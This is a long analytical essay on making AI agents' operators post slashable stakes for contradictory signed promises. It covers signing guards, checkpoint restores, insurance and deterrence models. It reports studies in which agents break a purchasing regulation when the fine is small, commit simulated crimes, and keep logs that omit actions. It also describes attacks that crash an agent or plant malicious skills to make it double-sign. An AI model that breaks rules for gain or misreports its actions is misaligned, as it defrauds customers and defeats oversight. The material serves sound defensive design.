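Business confidentiality often keeps the two records apart. In Eberhardt and Habiba's main example, an airline's agent books stranded passengers into three competing hotels. Each hotel may see only its own exchange with the airline, so if the agent made contradictory promises to the hotels, only the airline would have the evidence.

A log kept by the agent would not solve the problem, because the agent could leave out the second booking. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which an agent's signed log passes every integrity check but lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the agent's account. Signatures and hashes can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that the log is complete.

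The agent could record each booking in a public log, with the server, hour and booking number in plain text and the buyer and price sealed. The lab would pay only after finding its own entry in the log. The studio would then see an earlier entry for the same slot and refuse to pay, which would prevent the double booking rather than just expose it. If the agent published a second entry anyway, the two signed entries would be enough evidence, because the rule requires only that the records differ. Competitors would still learn how busy each server was.

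The log's operator could cheat by showing the lab one version and the studio another. IETF's *The Agent Record* (2026), a draft internet standard for public logs of agents' activities, addresses this with independent witnesses. In the existing version, the operator signs a summary of the entire log every five minutes, and witnesses check that it extends the previous summary before adding their own signatures. Any two people can compare summaries to tell whether the operator has shown them conflicting versions. More than 600 agents use this log, but it has no rule for when their promises conflict and takes no stake.

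### Lies that never conflict

An agent that lies consistently never produces a contradiction. It could sell an hour on a server that doesn't exist, and if it sold that hour only once, no second record would contradict the first. Cochinescu describes the same problem in supply chains, where a supplier's records might all agree with each other and all be false. Catching such a supplier takes information from outside, for example from an inspector or a trusted sensor.

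A dishonest operator can also cheat without leaving a provable contradiction. It could list one machine under two names, gpu-17 and gpu-31, and sell the same hour under each. The two records would have different subjects, so only someone who inspected the hardware would discover the trick. It could also sell the hour again through a second agent with its own key, as in the earlier haulier example. Or it could sell the hour once and fail to provide the server, which is non-performance and leaves no conflicting signature.

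If contradictions are the only offence that costs agents and operators money, they have a reason to prefer these methods. The conflict rule should reduce double-selling, but it might replace some of it with fraud that is harder to prove.

### Equivocation proofs for AI agents so far

*Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) applies equivocation proofs directly to AI agents. In the paper's setting, a user gives a task to one agent, which does part of it and passes the rest to another. Each agent signs a message containing the task's identifier, the step number, its results, the remaining work and a hash of the previous message. Agents pass on the full chain of messages with the task, so an auditor can later see which agent did what.

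Their conflict rule treats the task and step number as the slot. If an auditor has two different messages that one agent signed for the same step of the same task, the agent is malicious. This can be proved because an honest agent keeps a list of the steps it has accepted and never accepts one twice, so it signs only one message per step. A second valid message would have to be forged, which is infeasible.

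An agent might break this rule by sending different versions of the work to two other agents. If both versions reach the user, the user has the evidence. If only one does, the auditor can ask every agent authorized to work on the task for the messages it has seen. This solves the problem of separated evidence because the user lists the authorized agents at the start. A market of strangers has no such list, so nobody would know which other customers of the GPU agent to ask.

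The protocol identifies culprits but takes no stake. It would also miss the double-booked server, because the lab's job and the studio's job would have different task identifiers. Mih's draft standard would miss it too, because it allows only one signed response per request. Under that rule, an agent would contradict itself by giving two responses to the lab's request, but not by giving one to the lab and another to the studio.

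Laws and colleagues report that their auditor identified the attacker in 98% of cases on average. None of the 13 kinds of attack covered by this figure involves signing two messages for one step, so it does not test the equivocation proof. For misconduct that signatures cannot reveal, the auditor asks a language model to read the messages and name the culprit. When an agent had passed on false intermediate results, the model was right 83% of the time. It always names someone, so it blamed an innocent agent in the other 17%. A language model that judged promises written in free text might make similar mistakes, which would be hard to accept if each verdict cost someone a deposit.

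The software project Colibri comes closer to a penalty. Under its specification page *P3.5.1 — Equivocation Slasher*, an arbiter that signs two different votes in the same round loses 80% of its reputation score. The penalty covers votes, not promises, and the arbiter loses no money. As of early December 2026, no published design seems to confiscate a deposit from an AI agent for signing contradictory promises.

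The existing designs provide most of what is needed to prove a contradiction, but they assume that an honest agent always has a complete record of what it has signed. Laws and colleagues' proof that a double-signer is malicious depends on this assumption, which may be false if the operator restores the agent from a backup or runs two copies with the same key.

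## Copied agents, stolen keys and accidental contradictions

Two conflicting signatures prove that someone used a key twice, but they don't prove that anyone meant to deceive. Most slashed validators have made mistakes, so operators have developed several safeguards against accidents. Agents need similar safeguards because people routinely copy, restart and rewind them.

### How validators avoid signing twice

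The basic safeguard is a local database of past signatures. According to Sigma Prime's *Slashing Protection*, the validator program Lighthouse records every block and vote it signs and won't sign anything conflicting. *EIP-3076* (Sproul, Saint-Leger and Ryan, 2020) defines a common file format for such records. A complete record holds every signed message, while a minimal one holds only the latest, like the two numbers that Teku stores. The minimal record is simpler but blocks some harmless votes. For example, a validator that has signed 4→5 and 4→9 could legally sign 4→7, but a program that stores only the highest target won't sign it, and the validator loses the reward.

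An operator who moves a validator's key to another program has to move the record of its past votes too. Sproul and colleagues describe a validator whose clock runs a day fast, so it votes in 225 future epochs. If its operator then switches programs without copying the record, the validator risks a double vote as each of those epochs arrives. An out-of-date copy is also dangerous, so they advise exporting the record only after the old program has stopped.

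A local database can't help if a second machine runs the same key with its own database. Many programs therefore check for another copy of their key before they sign. Sigma Prime's *Doppelganger Protection* explains that Lighthouse doesn't vote for the first two or three epochs after starting and watches for votes from its own key. FP Validated, a company that runs validators, accepts about 13 minutes without rewards at each start to make this check. At the rates given earlier, an isolated slashing costs more than 2,000 times as much as such a pause. However, two copies that start together may both detect nothing and begin to vote. The Lighthouse developer paulhauner also warned that faults in the check could easily stop the whole network, since validators that wrongly detect a copy don't vote.

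A remote signer is a separate program that holds the key and signs for the other machines. When several signers share one database, database locking allows only one of them to sign each message, according to Consensys' *Slashing protection*. *Ethereum anti-slashing strategies* (2023), by Emmanuel N. of the staking company Kiln, lists no known weakness in this method, but FP Validated points out that a signer connected to an empty database will approve anything.

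Operators can also split a key so that, for example, any two of three machines can sign together. Horcrux, a program for Cosmos validators, uses this method to keep signing through an outage without a spare machine that might start signing while the original is still running. Splitting the key this way prevents double-signing if no machine helps sign a second message for the same position, because any two pairs share at least one machine, which would have to help sign both messages.

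Safrochain's *Remote signing* says that a two-of-three group tolerates one compromised machine. That machine can't forge a signature alone, because one part of the key is useless without another. But if the machines don't share a record of what they have signed, it could sign one vote with the first honest machine and a conflicting vote with the second. Requiring three of four machines would prevent this, because any two groups of three have two machines in common, and at least one of those is honest.

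| Safeguard | Main gap | Cost in availability |
|---|---|---|
| Local database | A second machine with its own database | An occasional missed vote |
| Listening at the start | A copy that starts at the same time or later | About 13 minutes per start |
| Remote signer with one database | A lost database, or a copy of the key elsewhere | All signing stops if the signer or database fails |
| Split key | Too many compromised machines | Slower signing, and none if too few machines are reachable |

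FP Validated also does not let software automatically replace a validator that seems dead, because the old machine may still be signing. A person must first confirm that it has stopped. Ordinary web services replace machines that seem dead automatically, and most AI agents run on systems built for web services.

### Agents that restart without their promises

Software that runs AI agents often saves periodic copies of their state, called checkpoints. After a crash or a bad decision, the operator can return the agent to a checkpoint and try again, but this does not undo anything that has happened outside the agent since the checkpoint was saved.

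Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ACRFence* how restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can make it repeat a payment. In their example, an agent sends Bob $500 and then asks a service that Bob controls to confirm receipt. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the software restores it to a checkpoint before the transfer. An ordinary program would repeat the identical request, and the bank would recognize the reference number. A language model writes a new request with a different reference number, so Bob receives $1,000. In tests with a simulated bank, all ten restored agents paid twice, and none of the ten agents that ran without a restore did. Zheng and colleagues also found reports of repeated actions or similar faults in all 12 agent systems they surveyed.

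A restored agent can equivocate in the same way. Suppose the GPU rental agent signs booking 1 for the genetics lab at 09:00, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint made at 08:55. Its saved state shows the hour as free, so it signs booking 1 for the film studio at 09:10. Signing booking 1 for the lab again would also create a conflict if the signing time differed, although the rule could exempt this case by ignoring the signing time when the buyer and terms are identical.

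These differences are common. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) restored agents from checkpoints in 1,735 test runs for *Safe to Resume?*. In 67.7% of the runs, the agent's second attempt differed from its first in a way that could affect the task's outcome. Only 2.3% of runs left an outside action missing from the agent's records, but few of the tasks involved such actions, whereas a booking agent takes one every time it signs a promise.

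Restoring an agent can also let it reuse a permission it has already used. Zheng and colleagues had an agent use a single-use approval, restored the agent to its state before that use, and had it try again. Repeat attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, and all failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. A lab's signed release is a similar permission, so a restored agent could attach the same release to booking 2 for the studio and then to booking 2 for someone else.

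Agents can contradict themselves without a restart. Operators run copies in parallel to serve more customers, and each copy may have access only to its own conversations. A single agent can also lose a promise, because a language model works from a limited amount of text at each step, called its context. When a conversation grows too long, the software cuts or summarizes the older parts, which may include the promise.

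### A signing guard outside the model

A signing guard is an ordinary program that holds the agent's key and checks each proposed commitment against a log. The model can ask for a signature but can't produce one. All copies of the agent use the same guard, which handles a request as follows:

1. It reads the rulebook, subject and slot from the proposed record, using the same definitions as the ledger that holds the stake.
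2. It tries to reserve that slot in the log for the exact record. The database allows one entry per slot, so if two copies ask at once, only one succeeds.
3. Once the log has saved the record permanently, the guard signs it and returns the signature.
4. If the slot already has an entry, the guard refuses any different record. It can send back the stored record and its signature, so a restored agent learns what it promised.

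This prevents equivocation however the model behaves, even if it is confused, manipulated or trying to cheat. Only the guard has the key, and it signs only records in the log. The log never holds two records for one slot and never loses an entry, so two different records for the same slot can't both have valid signatures.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters. For most actions, neither order is safe. Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 payments, messages and resource changes after the agent had either acted or saved its record, but before it had done both. Recovery repeated the action in 90 cases when the agent had acted first, and skipped an action that had never happened in 93 cases when it had saved the record first. Commitments avoid this problem because signing an identical record twice is harmless. If the guard crashes after saving a record, it can sign the stored record when it restarts.

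Zheng and colleagues propose, but have not built, a comparable log for agents' irreversible actions. After a restore, a second language model would judge whether a new request means the same as an earlier one. A guard for commitments doesn't need that judgment because it can compare fixed fields exactly. Aztec's *High Availability Sequencers* describes a working precedent from a blockchain built on Ethereum. Two machines with the same key both try to sign each message, but a shared database lets only the first attempt succeed.

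The guard's main drawback is the same as a remote signer's: if it fails, no copy can make a commitment. Unlike a validator, an agent sells many separate things, so it could divide them among several guards. One guard could handle servers 1 to 4 and another servers 5 to 8. Each could keep working if the connection between them failed, and they could not contradict each other because they would never sign for the same slot. But the operator might turn away a customer at one guard while the other had a free server.

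Losing the log is a harder problem for an agent than for a validator. Validators vote in order of time, so one that has lost its record can wait until the present is safely past its last vote. Agents can sell slots in any order. On 1 March an agent might sell an hour on 20 March before one on 4 March, so a guard that recorded only the latest slot would have to refuse all earlier ones, blocking most of the agent's business. The guard needs a complete record of all future slots, although it can delete past ones if it refuses to sign for them again. If an operator restores the guard itself from an old backup, the guard must stop signing until the operator has recovered the missing entries from customers or a public log. If the operator can't recover them, it should retire the key and start with a new one.

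Experiments with simulated agent societies also suggest that blocking an action is more reliable than punishing it. Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026), in *Guardrails Between Agents*, put ten agents based on xAI's Grok models in a simulated town where they could steal, punch and intimidate. In eight runs with software that refused those actions, the agents attempted them 124 times and committed no crimes. But in another run, which allowed limited intimidation, the agents used up the allowance and turned to punching. A guard against double-signing could similarly push agents towards frauds that don't involve contradictory commitments.

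A guard protects an operator from its own agent, but customers can't see whether the operator has installed one, or whether a second copy of the key exists outside it. The stake remains useful because it gives the operator a reason to install the guard and leave it on.

### Stolen keys and manipulated agents

Anyone who obtains an agent's key can sign two conflicting records and get its stake burned. A competitor might do this to put the agent out of business. The thief can also report the conflict and collect the bounty if the ledger pays one for evidence. But nobody can frame an agent without its key. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulation, a dishonest organization that hosted the only log upheld all 55 of its own false accusations. Those accusations would have failed under a rule that required two signatures from the accused.

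An attacker may not need to steal the key. In the payment example, Bob gained $500 by crashing the agent at the right moment. A customer could do the same to an agent without a guard by booking an hour under one name, triggering a restore, and requesting the same hour under another name. The customer would then hold both halves of the evidence, even though the agent and its operator had acted in good faith. An attacker can also use a "skill", a file of instructions that an operator adds to an agent. Wu and colleagues wrote malicious skills to exploit 30 of the faults they had found in restored agents, and succeeded every time.

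A guard stops this attack by refusing the second record. It doesn't prevent a manipulated agent from signing one bad record for every free slot, for example by selling a month of server time for a cent. Those promises wouldn't conflict, so the stake wouldn't be slashed, but the operator would have to honour the bookings or break them. The guard could also enforce a minimum price, limit bookings per customer, and require a person's approval for large sales.

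Splitting the key makes theft harder, and giving each line of business its own key limits the damage. Operators also need a way to cancel a stolen key. If they could escape the penalty by reporting a theft after being caught, every cheat would do so. A workable rule would hold the operator responsible for all records that appeared in a public log before the key was cancelled, and void any that appeared later. It would go by when a record entered the log, because a thief could backdate the time written in the record itself.

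### Punishing accidents

Slashing is a form of strict liability, so the operator pays whether or not they were careless. Under a fault standard, the operator would pay only if they had failed to take reasonable precautions. That sounds fairer, especially to the victim of a skilled thief.

But the evidence of fault would come mostly from the accused operator. A dishonest operator could start a second copy of its agent on purpose, sell the same hour twice, and present logs of an apparently innocent restart. An investigator would need access to the operator's systems to tell this from a real accident, and the investigation would cost far more than most agent transactions. Strict liability requires only the two signatures as evidence. It also gives operators a reason to take precautions that an investigator would not notice or think to require.

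As with validators, penalizing operators regardless of intent is easier to defend if the offence is easy to avoid. A signing guard makes accidental contradictions fairly easy for the operator to avoid, and the customer has no comparable way to prevent them. Theft is harder to justify penalizing, because even a careful operator can have a key stolen. The rule would also discourage some honest operators from offering agents at all. Deterring careless operators might be reasonable, but the rule would also deter small firms that can't afford a well-protected signer.

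Other proposals for agents reserve automatic payment for clearer cases. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a deposit that compensates customers for damage such as an overly broad deletion of data. Software calculates the payment if the infrastructure provider has signed the record of what happened, or if anyone can check the record independently. If only the operator's software signed it, the claim goes to arbitration, because that signature is only as trustworthy as the operator's key.

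A scheme for contradictory promises could combine strict liability with a penalty that depends on intent. The ledger would automatically take enough from the operator to compensate the second buyer, who has lost the same hour whether the cause was fraud or a restart. It would hold a further punitive amount until an arbitrator decided whether the operator had acted deliberately. Small disputes would rarely justify arbitration, so most operators would face only strict liability for a limited sum.

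### Whether the penalty changes the agent or the operator

Losing a stake could change the choices of the agent or of the operator, who usually supplies the money. No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether putting a slashable deposit behind a language-model agent's promises makes the agent contradict itself less. Several have tested other penalties, with mixed results.

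The most relevant study is *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Okamoto and colleagues varied the rule's wording and the fine described to the assistant, and ran each combination 25 times.

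A small fine could lead to less compliance than no fine. When the rule was a plain command with no stated penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed it every time. When the instructions added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. A likely audit and a $7,200 fine brought it back to 100%. Some models apparently treated the small fine as a price worth paying, since breaking the rule saved $2,400 for certain. Five of the twelve models stayed at 100% under the same command with the small fine, although the paper's introduction describes the effect as universal.

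Other pressures could outweigh the penalty. When the rule was worded as a neutral statement, the fine was small, and an employee mentioned an urgent deadline, compliance fell to 9% or less in every model. The fines were hypothetical, and no assistant had a balance to lose or had ever been fined.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues penalized agents in their simulation, and the punished agents typically committed another crime within one simulated hour. This evidence against fines is weakened because one agent, whose instructions told it to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 punishments, and because crime was profitable on average. A crime earned 80 points of influence and a proven report took away 210, but witnesses and victims reported only about a third of crimes, so the expected penalty was at most about 69 points. The other agents committed 11 crimes when signed records made proof certain,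 compared with 28 when proof depended on witnesses, but with signed records their instructions also told them that proof was certain.

Other experiments are also inconclusive. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found that a scoring penalty for harm made some agents choose safer ways to help and others stop helping. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), agents decided how much to pay into a common fund and could punish one another. Punishment slightly reduced their contributions.

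Penalties are more likely to affect operators. FP Validated takes precautions because its operators fear slashing. The company writes that a single slashing wipes out years of rewards, which was roughly right before the Pectra upgrade. An isolated offence now costs two or three months of income, counting the rewards missed during the wait, but the company still forbids automatic replacements. It may be more worried about losing customers, or about the much larger penalty for an accident that gets many validators slashed at once.

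An agent's operator has even more choices. In Okamoto and colleagues' main tests, average compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model, and neither standard benchmarks nor developers' descriptions predicted the ranking. An operator with money at stake would have a reason to test models on its own tasks before choosing one. It could also decide what to tell the agent about the penalty. Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving the amount out of the instructions for models that treat fines as prices, because mentioning a small stake might encourage the conduct the stake is meant to prevent.

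Bindschaedler and colleagues allow a third party to post the deposit as a guarantor for the operator. A guarantor that backed many agents could require a signing guard, inspect how each operator stores its keys, and charge more to operators that restore agents carelessly. But an operator with none of its own money at risk would be careful only if the guarantor could make it pay after a loss.

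## How large an agent's stake must be

A stake deters a dishonest operator only if the expected penalty exceeds the expected profit from cheating. The comparison depends on g, how much more the operator gains from a contradiction than from honest dealing; p, the chance that someone finds both signed records and submits them in time; and S, the amount the ledger then takes.

### Whether the cheat keeps the money

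Suppose the GPU rental agent can gain $10,000 by selling the same week on a large cluster twice, and its operator puts the chance of detection at 50%. If the buyers' money is still in escrow, meaning that a third party holds it until delivery, detection cancels the sale and wipes out the gain. The operator then gains g with probability 1 − p and loses S with probability p, for an expected profit of

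(1 − p)g − pS

Cheating doesn't pay if this is negative, so the stake must satisfy

S > g(1 − p)/p

In the example, the stake must exceed $10,000. If the buyers have already paid and the operator has moved the money, detection costs the operator the stake but not the gain. The expected profit is now g − pS, and the condition becomes

S > g/p

The same contradiction then requires a stake of more than $20,000. Cochinescu derives both conditions in *ECO/CPO-DAG* and recommends designing for the case where the cheat keeps the gains. In a supply chain, the counterfeit part is often installed and the payment cleared before anyone finds the contradiction.

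| Chance of detection | Stake if detection undoes the $10,000 gain | Stake if the cheat keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $1,111 | $11,111 |
| 50% | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 9% | $101,111 | $111,111 |

Escrow lowers the required stake by exactly g, which is a large share of the stake when detection is likely and a small share when it is rare. The 9% row is the earlier case where the lab and the studio each publish their record 30% of the time. There the operator would have to lock up more than ten times what it could steal, so a public log of bookings would probably help more than a larger stake.

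S is the amount the ledger takes, which may be much less than the deposit it holds. A ledger that takes 5% of the deposit, as the Cosmos Hub does, would need a deposit of $400,000 to impose a $20,000 penalty. S also excludes any bounty that the operator's friends could collect. A stake in a volatile coin needs a safety margin, because a $20,000 penalty in ether would be worth only $10,000 if the price halved.

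Both conditions assume an operator who cheats once and cares only about average profit. Cochinescu notes that repeated dealings and a dislike of risk make deterrence easier. Accomplices who share one gain are also easier to deter. Four firms that split the $10,000 and keep it would need stakes of only $5,000 each. But accomplices can also agree not to report each other, which lowers p and raises the stake each one needs.

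### Twenty contradictions and one stake

An operator willing to lose the stake may as well cheat everyone at once. If the agent sells twenty clusters twice on the same day and keeps $10,000 from each, the operator gains $200,000 but can lose its $20,000 stake only once.

The stake the agent needs depends on whether watchers find its contradictions independently or all together. If they have an independent 50% chance of finding each one, they will almost certainly find at least one of the twenty, so a stake of just over $200,000 is enough, provided the ledger takes all of it for a single contradiction. But if one event, such as a leak of the agent's records, would expose either all twenty or none, the chance of any penalty remains 50% and the stake must exceed $400,000. A separate penalty of just over $20,000 per contradiction works in both cases, since the ledger punishes ten of them on average.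 It also requires a stake of just over $400,000, so that the ledger can collect all twenty penalties.

In *ECO/CPO-DAG*, a company's stake is αVR, where V is the value of the largest single transaction it can make a claim about, R is a risk factor based on its history, and α is a safety margin. With V = $10,000, R = 1 and α = 2, the stake is $20,000, however many claims the company has open.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a company that provides AI agents deposits money to back specific rules, such as emailing only people on a list. Users receive money from this reserve when a verifier confirms that an agent broke the rule. All users covered by a rule share one reserve. In the paper's example, the reserve is 1 ETH and each payout is 0.1 ETH, so after ten payouts the next user has to wait for someone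 to add money. The provider chooses the size of the reserve, which must cover at least one payout.

An agent with one cluster can promise it to a hundred customers, so adding up its real capacity doesn't show how large its stake must be. If records are private, buyers can't tell how many others rely on the same stake. The ledger could reserve part of the stake for each promise. A buyer would pay only after the ledger showed $20,000 reserved for its record, and the ledger would reject further reservations once the whole stake was reserved. The record's contents could stay private, since the ledger would need only the record's fingerprint and the amount.

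Separate reservations would also prevent a fraud that Hua and colleagues acknowledge in their scheme. A provider that knows how to make its agent break a rule can do so in its own sessions and claim the reserve before real users do. They point out that the provider could do this only once before losing its reputation, because everyone would see the empty reserve. But losing a reputation is a weak deterrent for an operator that can return under a new name. With reservations, a sister company could claim only the part reserved for its own record.

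Hua and colleagues suggest that restaking, which reuses one deposit to back several services, could make reserves more efficient. But an agent that cheated in every service at once would lose only that one deposit.

### When reputation is also at stake

So far the operator has had nothing to lose except the stake. In *Tempting the Agent*, Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli add reputation, which affects the choice in two ways. A good reputation brings business that the agent would lose by cheating, but it also means that customers entrust the agent with more money to steal. The model uses these terms:

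- v is the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in one period. It grows with the agent's ratings and the length of its record.
- θ is the share of v that the agent can steal.
- f is the fee for honest work, as a share of v.
- κS is the stake, as a share of v.
- κR is the fixed cost of starting again after cheating, for example under a new identity.
- a is the cost of keeping one dollar of stake locked for one period.

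In a single period, a cheat gets (θ − κS)v − κR. An honest agent gets (f − aκS)v, before the cost of doing the work. The two are equal when

κS = [θ − f − κR/v]/(1 − a)

Suppose the agent can steal half of what it handles, charges 5%, would pay 5% of its volume to start again, and loses 2% per period on locked money. The threshold is then 0.40/0.98, or about 41% of volume, so an agent trusted with $200,000 at a time would need a stake of about $82,000. Because the stake is a share of total volume, it grows with the number of open promises. But somebody has to measure that volume, which is hard if the promises are private.

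The 41% threshold is probably too low. If honest work costs the agent 3% of volume, the threshold rises to 44%. The model also assumes that every cheat loses its stake. A rule against contradictions would miss other kinds of theft and some contradictions. If a cheat loses its stake only with probability p, the denominator changes from 1 − a to p − a. At p = 0.5, the required stake is 83% of volume, which is more than the agent could steal. If p is no higher than a, no stake is large enough, because an honest agent pays at least as much to lock the money as a cheat expects to lose.

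Future business can reduce the stake an agent needs. In the model, a dollar earned next period is worth β dollars today, so steady honest work without a stake is worth fv/(1 − β). With a 5% fee and β = 0.95, that equals v, twice what the agent could steal at once, so the agent might stay honest without any stake. With β = 0.8, honest work is worth only a quarter of v, and a better reputation makes cheating more tempting because it increases the possible theft by more than the value of future fees. An agent whose operator expects to shut it down soon therefore needs a larger stake than one with a long future, even if they have the same rating.

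### When a larger stake weakens the incentive

Honest agents also pay for the stake. Keeping a dollar staked costs an honest agent a in every period, which has a present value of a/(1 − β). If a is greater than 1 − β, this is more than the dollar a cheat loses when its stake is slashed. With a = 0.075 and β = 0.95, for example, each dollar of stake costs an honest agent $1.50.

A larger stake can then make cheating relatively more attractive to an agent with a lot of business. The table shows this using values calculated from the model's formulas for a market where agents charge 10%, can steal 99% of what they handle, and can start again for free with 1% of the maximum volume. The calculation assumes reputations change extremely slowly. The values in the first three rows are multiples of the maximum volume.

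| | No stake | Stake of half the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Staying honest, for an agent at maximum volume | 2.00 | 1.25 |
| Cheating, for the same agent | 1.18 | 0.58 |
| Advantage of honesty | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Agents that cheat | Below 19% of maximum volume | Below 12% of maximum volume |

Fewer agents cheat when a stake is required, even though it gives the busiest agents less reason to stay honest. The agents that cheat in this market are small ones, which lose little by starting again and can steal repeatedly. A stake makes each theft less profitable. The busiest agents still don't cheat, because honest work pays well even after the cost of the stake.

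*Tempting the Agent* proves that a larger stake never widens the range of reputations at which cheating is profitable, provided that reputations change very slowly and locking the stake costs less than the agent earns in fees. When Gatta and colleagues solved the model numerically for faster changes, larger stakes generally narrowed that range. If locking the stake costs more than the fees, the proof does not hold, and a larger stake might lead to more cheating. The paper leaves that case for later work.

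In the model, honest agents with larger stakes also put less effort into their work. Effort earns better ratings and so more business, but each additional piece of business requires locking up more money. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. Paying interest on the stake would also help, since it lowers the cost of locking up money without reducing what a cheat loses.

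### What honest operators pay

An operator that could earn 5% elsewhere gives up $1,000 a year by locking $20,000 in an account without interest. Covering twenty promises with $400,000 would cost it $20,000 a year. A company that rents out large clusters may accept that, but it could exceed a small reseller's profit.

Accidental contradictions add to this cost. Suppose an honest operator has a 1% chance each year of an accident that looks like a $10,000 fraud. With a 50% chance of detection and a $20,000 stake, its expected loss is 1% × 50% × $20,000, or $100 a year. With a 9% chance of detection and a $111,111 stake, the expected loss is still about $100. Raising the stake to make up for poor detection keeps the average cost of accidents the same but concentrates it on fewer operators. A small firm that could survive losing $20,000 might go bankrupt after losing $111,111.

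Large deposits also attract thieves. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for governing groups of AI agents through programs on a blockchain, requires each agent to deposit a stake when it registers. A reviewer found that an early draft of the program returned the stake before deleting the agent's record, so an agent could have called the program again in between and withdrawn the same stake twice. Operators and customers have to trust that the program holding the money has no similar faults.

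### Operators who cannot afford the stake

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who can cause more harm than they can pay for have too little reason to be careful, because the law can't take more than they own. They also have little reason to buy liability insurance, since part of the premium would cover losses they would never have paid. A firm with $5,000 in assets has this problem if its agent could cost customers $50,000. An operator can also create the problem deliberately by putting each agent in a separate company with no assets.

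Requiring a stake in advance ensures that there is money to cover a penalty, but it excludes careful operators who don't have enough cash. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), another proposal for economies of AI agents, lists this as an open problem. It calls for penalties that discourage misconduct without making participation unprofitable for any type of agent.

Gary Becker and George Stigler's *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (1974) suggested a way to make such deposits cheaper for police officers and other enforcers who might take bribes. An officer would post a bond on joining, receive the interest on it while employed, and get it back on retirement unless dismissed for misconduct, so an honest officer would lose almost nothing. An employer that kept forfeited bonds would have a reason to accuse honest officers, but a ledger that requires two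 conflicting signatures from the accused as proof largely avoids this danger.

Interest doesn't help an operator who can't raise the bond. Such an operator could start with small promises and build up a stake by leaving part of each fee in the deposit, much as Slasher locked up validators' rewards. This would be slow. An agent that earned $1,000 a month and left half in the deposit would need 40 months to reach $20,000.

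### Insurance and pooled stake

Someone else could provide the money. In Hua, Peng and colleagues' *Quantifying Trust* (2026), an underwriter assesses a job in which an agent will handle a customer's money, charges a premium, and promises to reimburse the customer if the job fails in specified ways. The underwriter may demand collateral from the operator, but this can be less than the possible loss. The paper compares this with the performance bonds that insurers issue for building contractors. A careful operator with little cash could get work this way if the underwriter could tell it was careful.

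Insurance for the operator's own loss is more dangerous. If an operator insures all but the first $1,000 of its $20,000 stake, it loses only $500 on average at a 50% chance of detection, compared with a gain of $10,000. The insurer would have to refuse claims for deliberate contradictions, but it can't tell from two signatures whether a contradiction was deliberate. A performance bond avoids this problem in principle because the insurer that pays the customer can then recover the money from the contractor. With agents, that works only if the insurer can find the operator and the operator has assets, so the problem Shavell described remains.

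Companies already sell Ethereum validators insurance against slashing. Nexus Mutual's *ETH Slashing Cover terms* provide for payment when penalties within a 40-day period exceed a deductible, up to a limit per validator. The terms don't list deliberate double-signing as an exclusion, although the members who assess claims can decide whether to approve them. The omission probably matters little for validators, who rarely have anything to gain by double-signing, but a similar policy for agents could reimburse an agent penalized for fraud.

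The terms exclude penalties caused by bugs in Ethereum software or by network-wide problems that affect more than 10% of validators. If validators with 10% of the stake were slashed together, the correlation penalty would take 30% of each balance, so customers could have no cover when their losses were largest. Insurers of AI agents would likewise have reason to exclude faults in a widely used language model, because one fault could lead to many claims at once.

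Insurers can still cover sizeable accidents. Cryptonewz (2025) reports that the 2023 slashings at Bitcoin Suisse cost the company almost $200,000. Nexus Mutual's *A New Layer of Protection for ether.fi* announces cover of up to 15,000 ETH for one of the largest staking companies. With about 36 million ETH staked, Ethereum would take roughly that amount from validators holding a little over 1% of all stake if they were slashed together. Nexus Mutual adds that traditional insurers lacked both the expertise and the willingness to cover a risk this size, though it has a commercial interest in saying so.

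The currency of the insurance also matters. According to FF News' *Soter Insure Issues World’s First Ethereum-Denominated Slashing Insurance Policy*, earlier policies had limits in dollars, but validators lose ether when slashed, so a rise in the price of ether could leave a validator underinsured.

Insurers have less experience with AI agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the risk as largely unpriced because the technology changes faster than insurers can collect data on losses. It reports that nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses said they had mature controls for autonomous agents. An insurer that can't tell careful operators from careless ones has to charge both the same, which gives operators much less financial reason to be careful. Contradictory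 promises may be easier to insure against than most agent risks because an insurer can check whether an operator uses a signing guard.

Operators could also pool their stakes. *AgentCity* includes functions for this and an insurance fund that receives half of all slashed stake. Suppose ten operators each put $2,000 into a $20,000 pool backing all their promises. A member that cheats loses $2,000 of its own money and $18,000 of the others'. The pool can compensate a customer in full, but it deters each member no more than a $2,000 stake would, unless the other members can punish cheating themselves. Members would at least have a reason to inspect each other's systems and expel careless operators, just as Polkadot's nominators have had a reason to choose validators carefully.

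Insurance and pools are better suited to compensating customers than to deterring operators. The operator's own uninsured money should be enough to deter it from double-booking. If a double booking earns the operator $10,000 but ruins a lab's $50,000 experiment, a $20,000 stake of the operator's own money could deter it, and an insurer or a pool could cover the other $30,000 of the lab's loss. This would let operators take on work whose possible damage exceeds their wealth, but it wouldn't help those who can't raise the $20,000 stake.

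### When the operator can take the stake back

Hua and colleagues keep a provider's insurance reserve locked for 30 days after the provider withdraws a rule, or longer if a claim is still open. That suits rules about what an agent does during a session. For advance bookings, like the truck in the earlier example, the 30 days should instead start on the latest expiry date in any promise the agent has signed.

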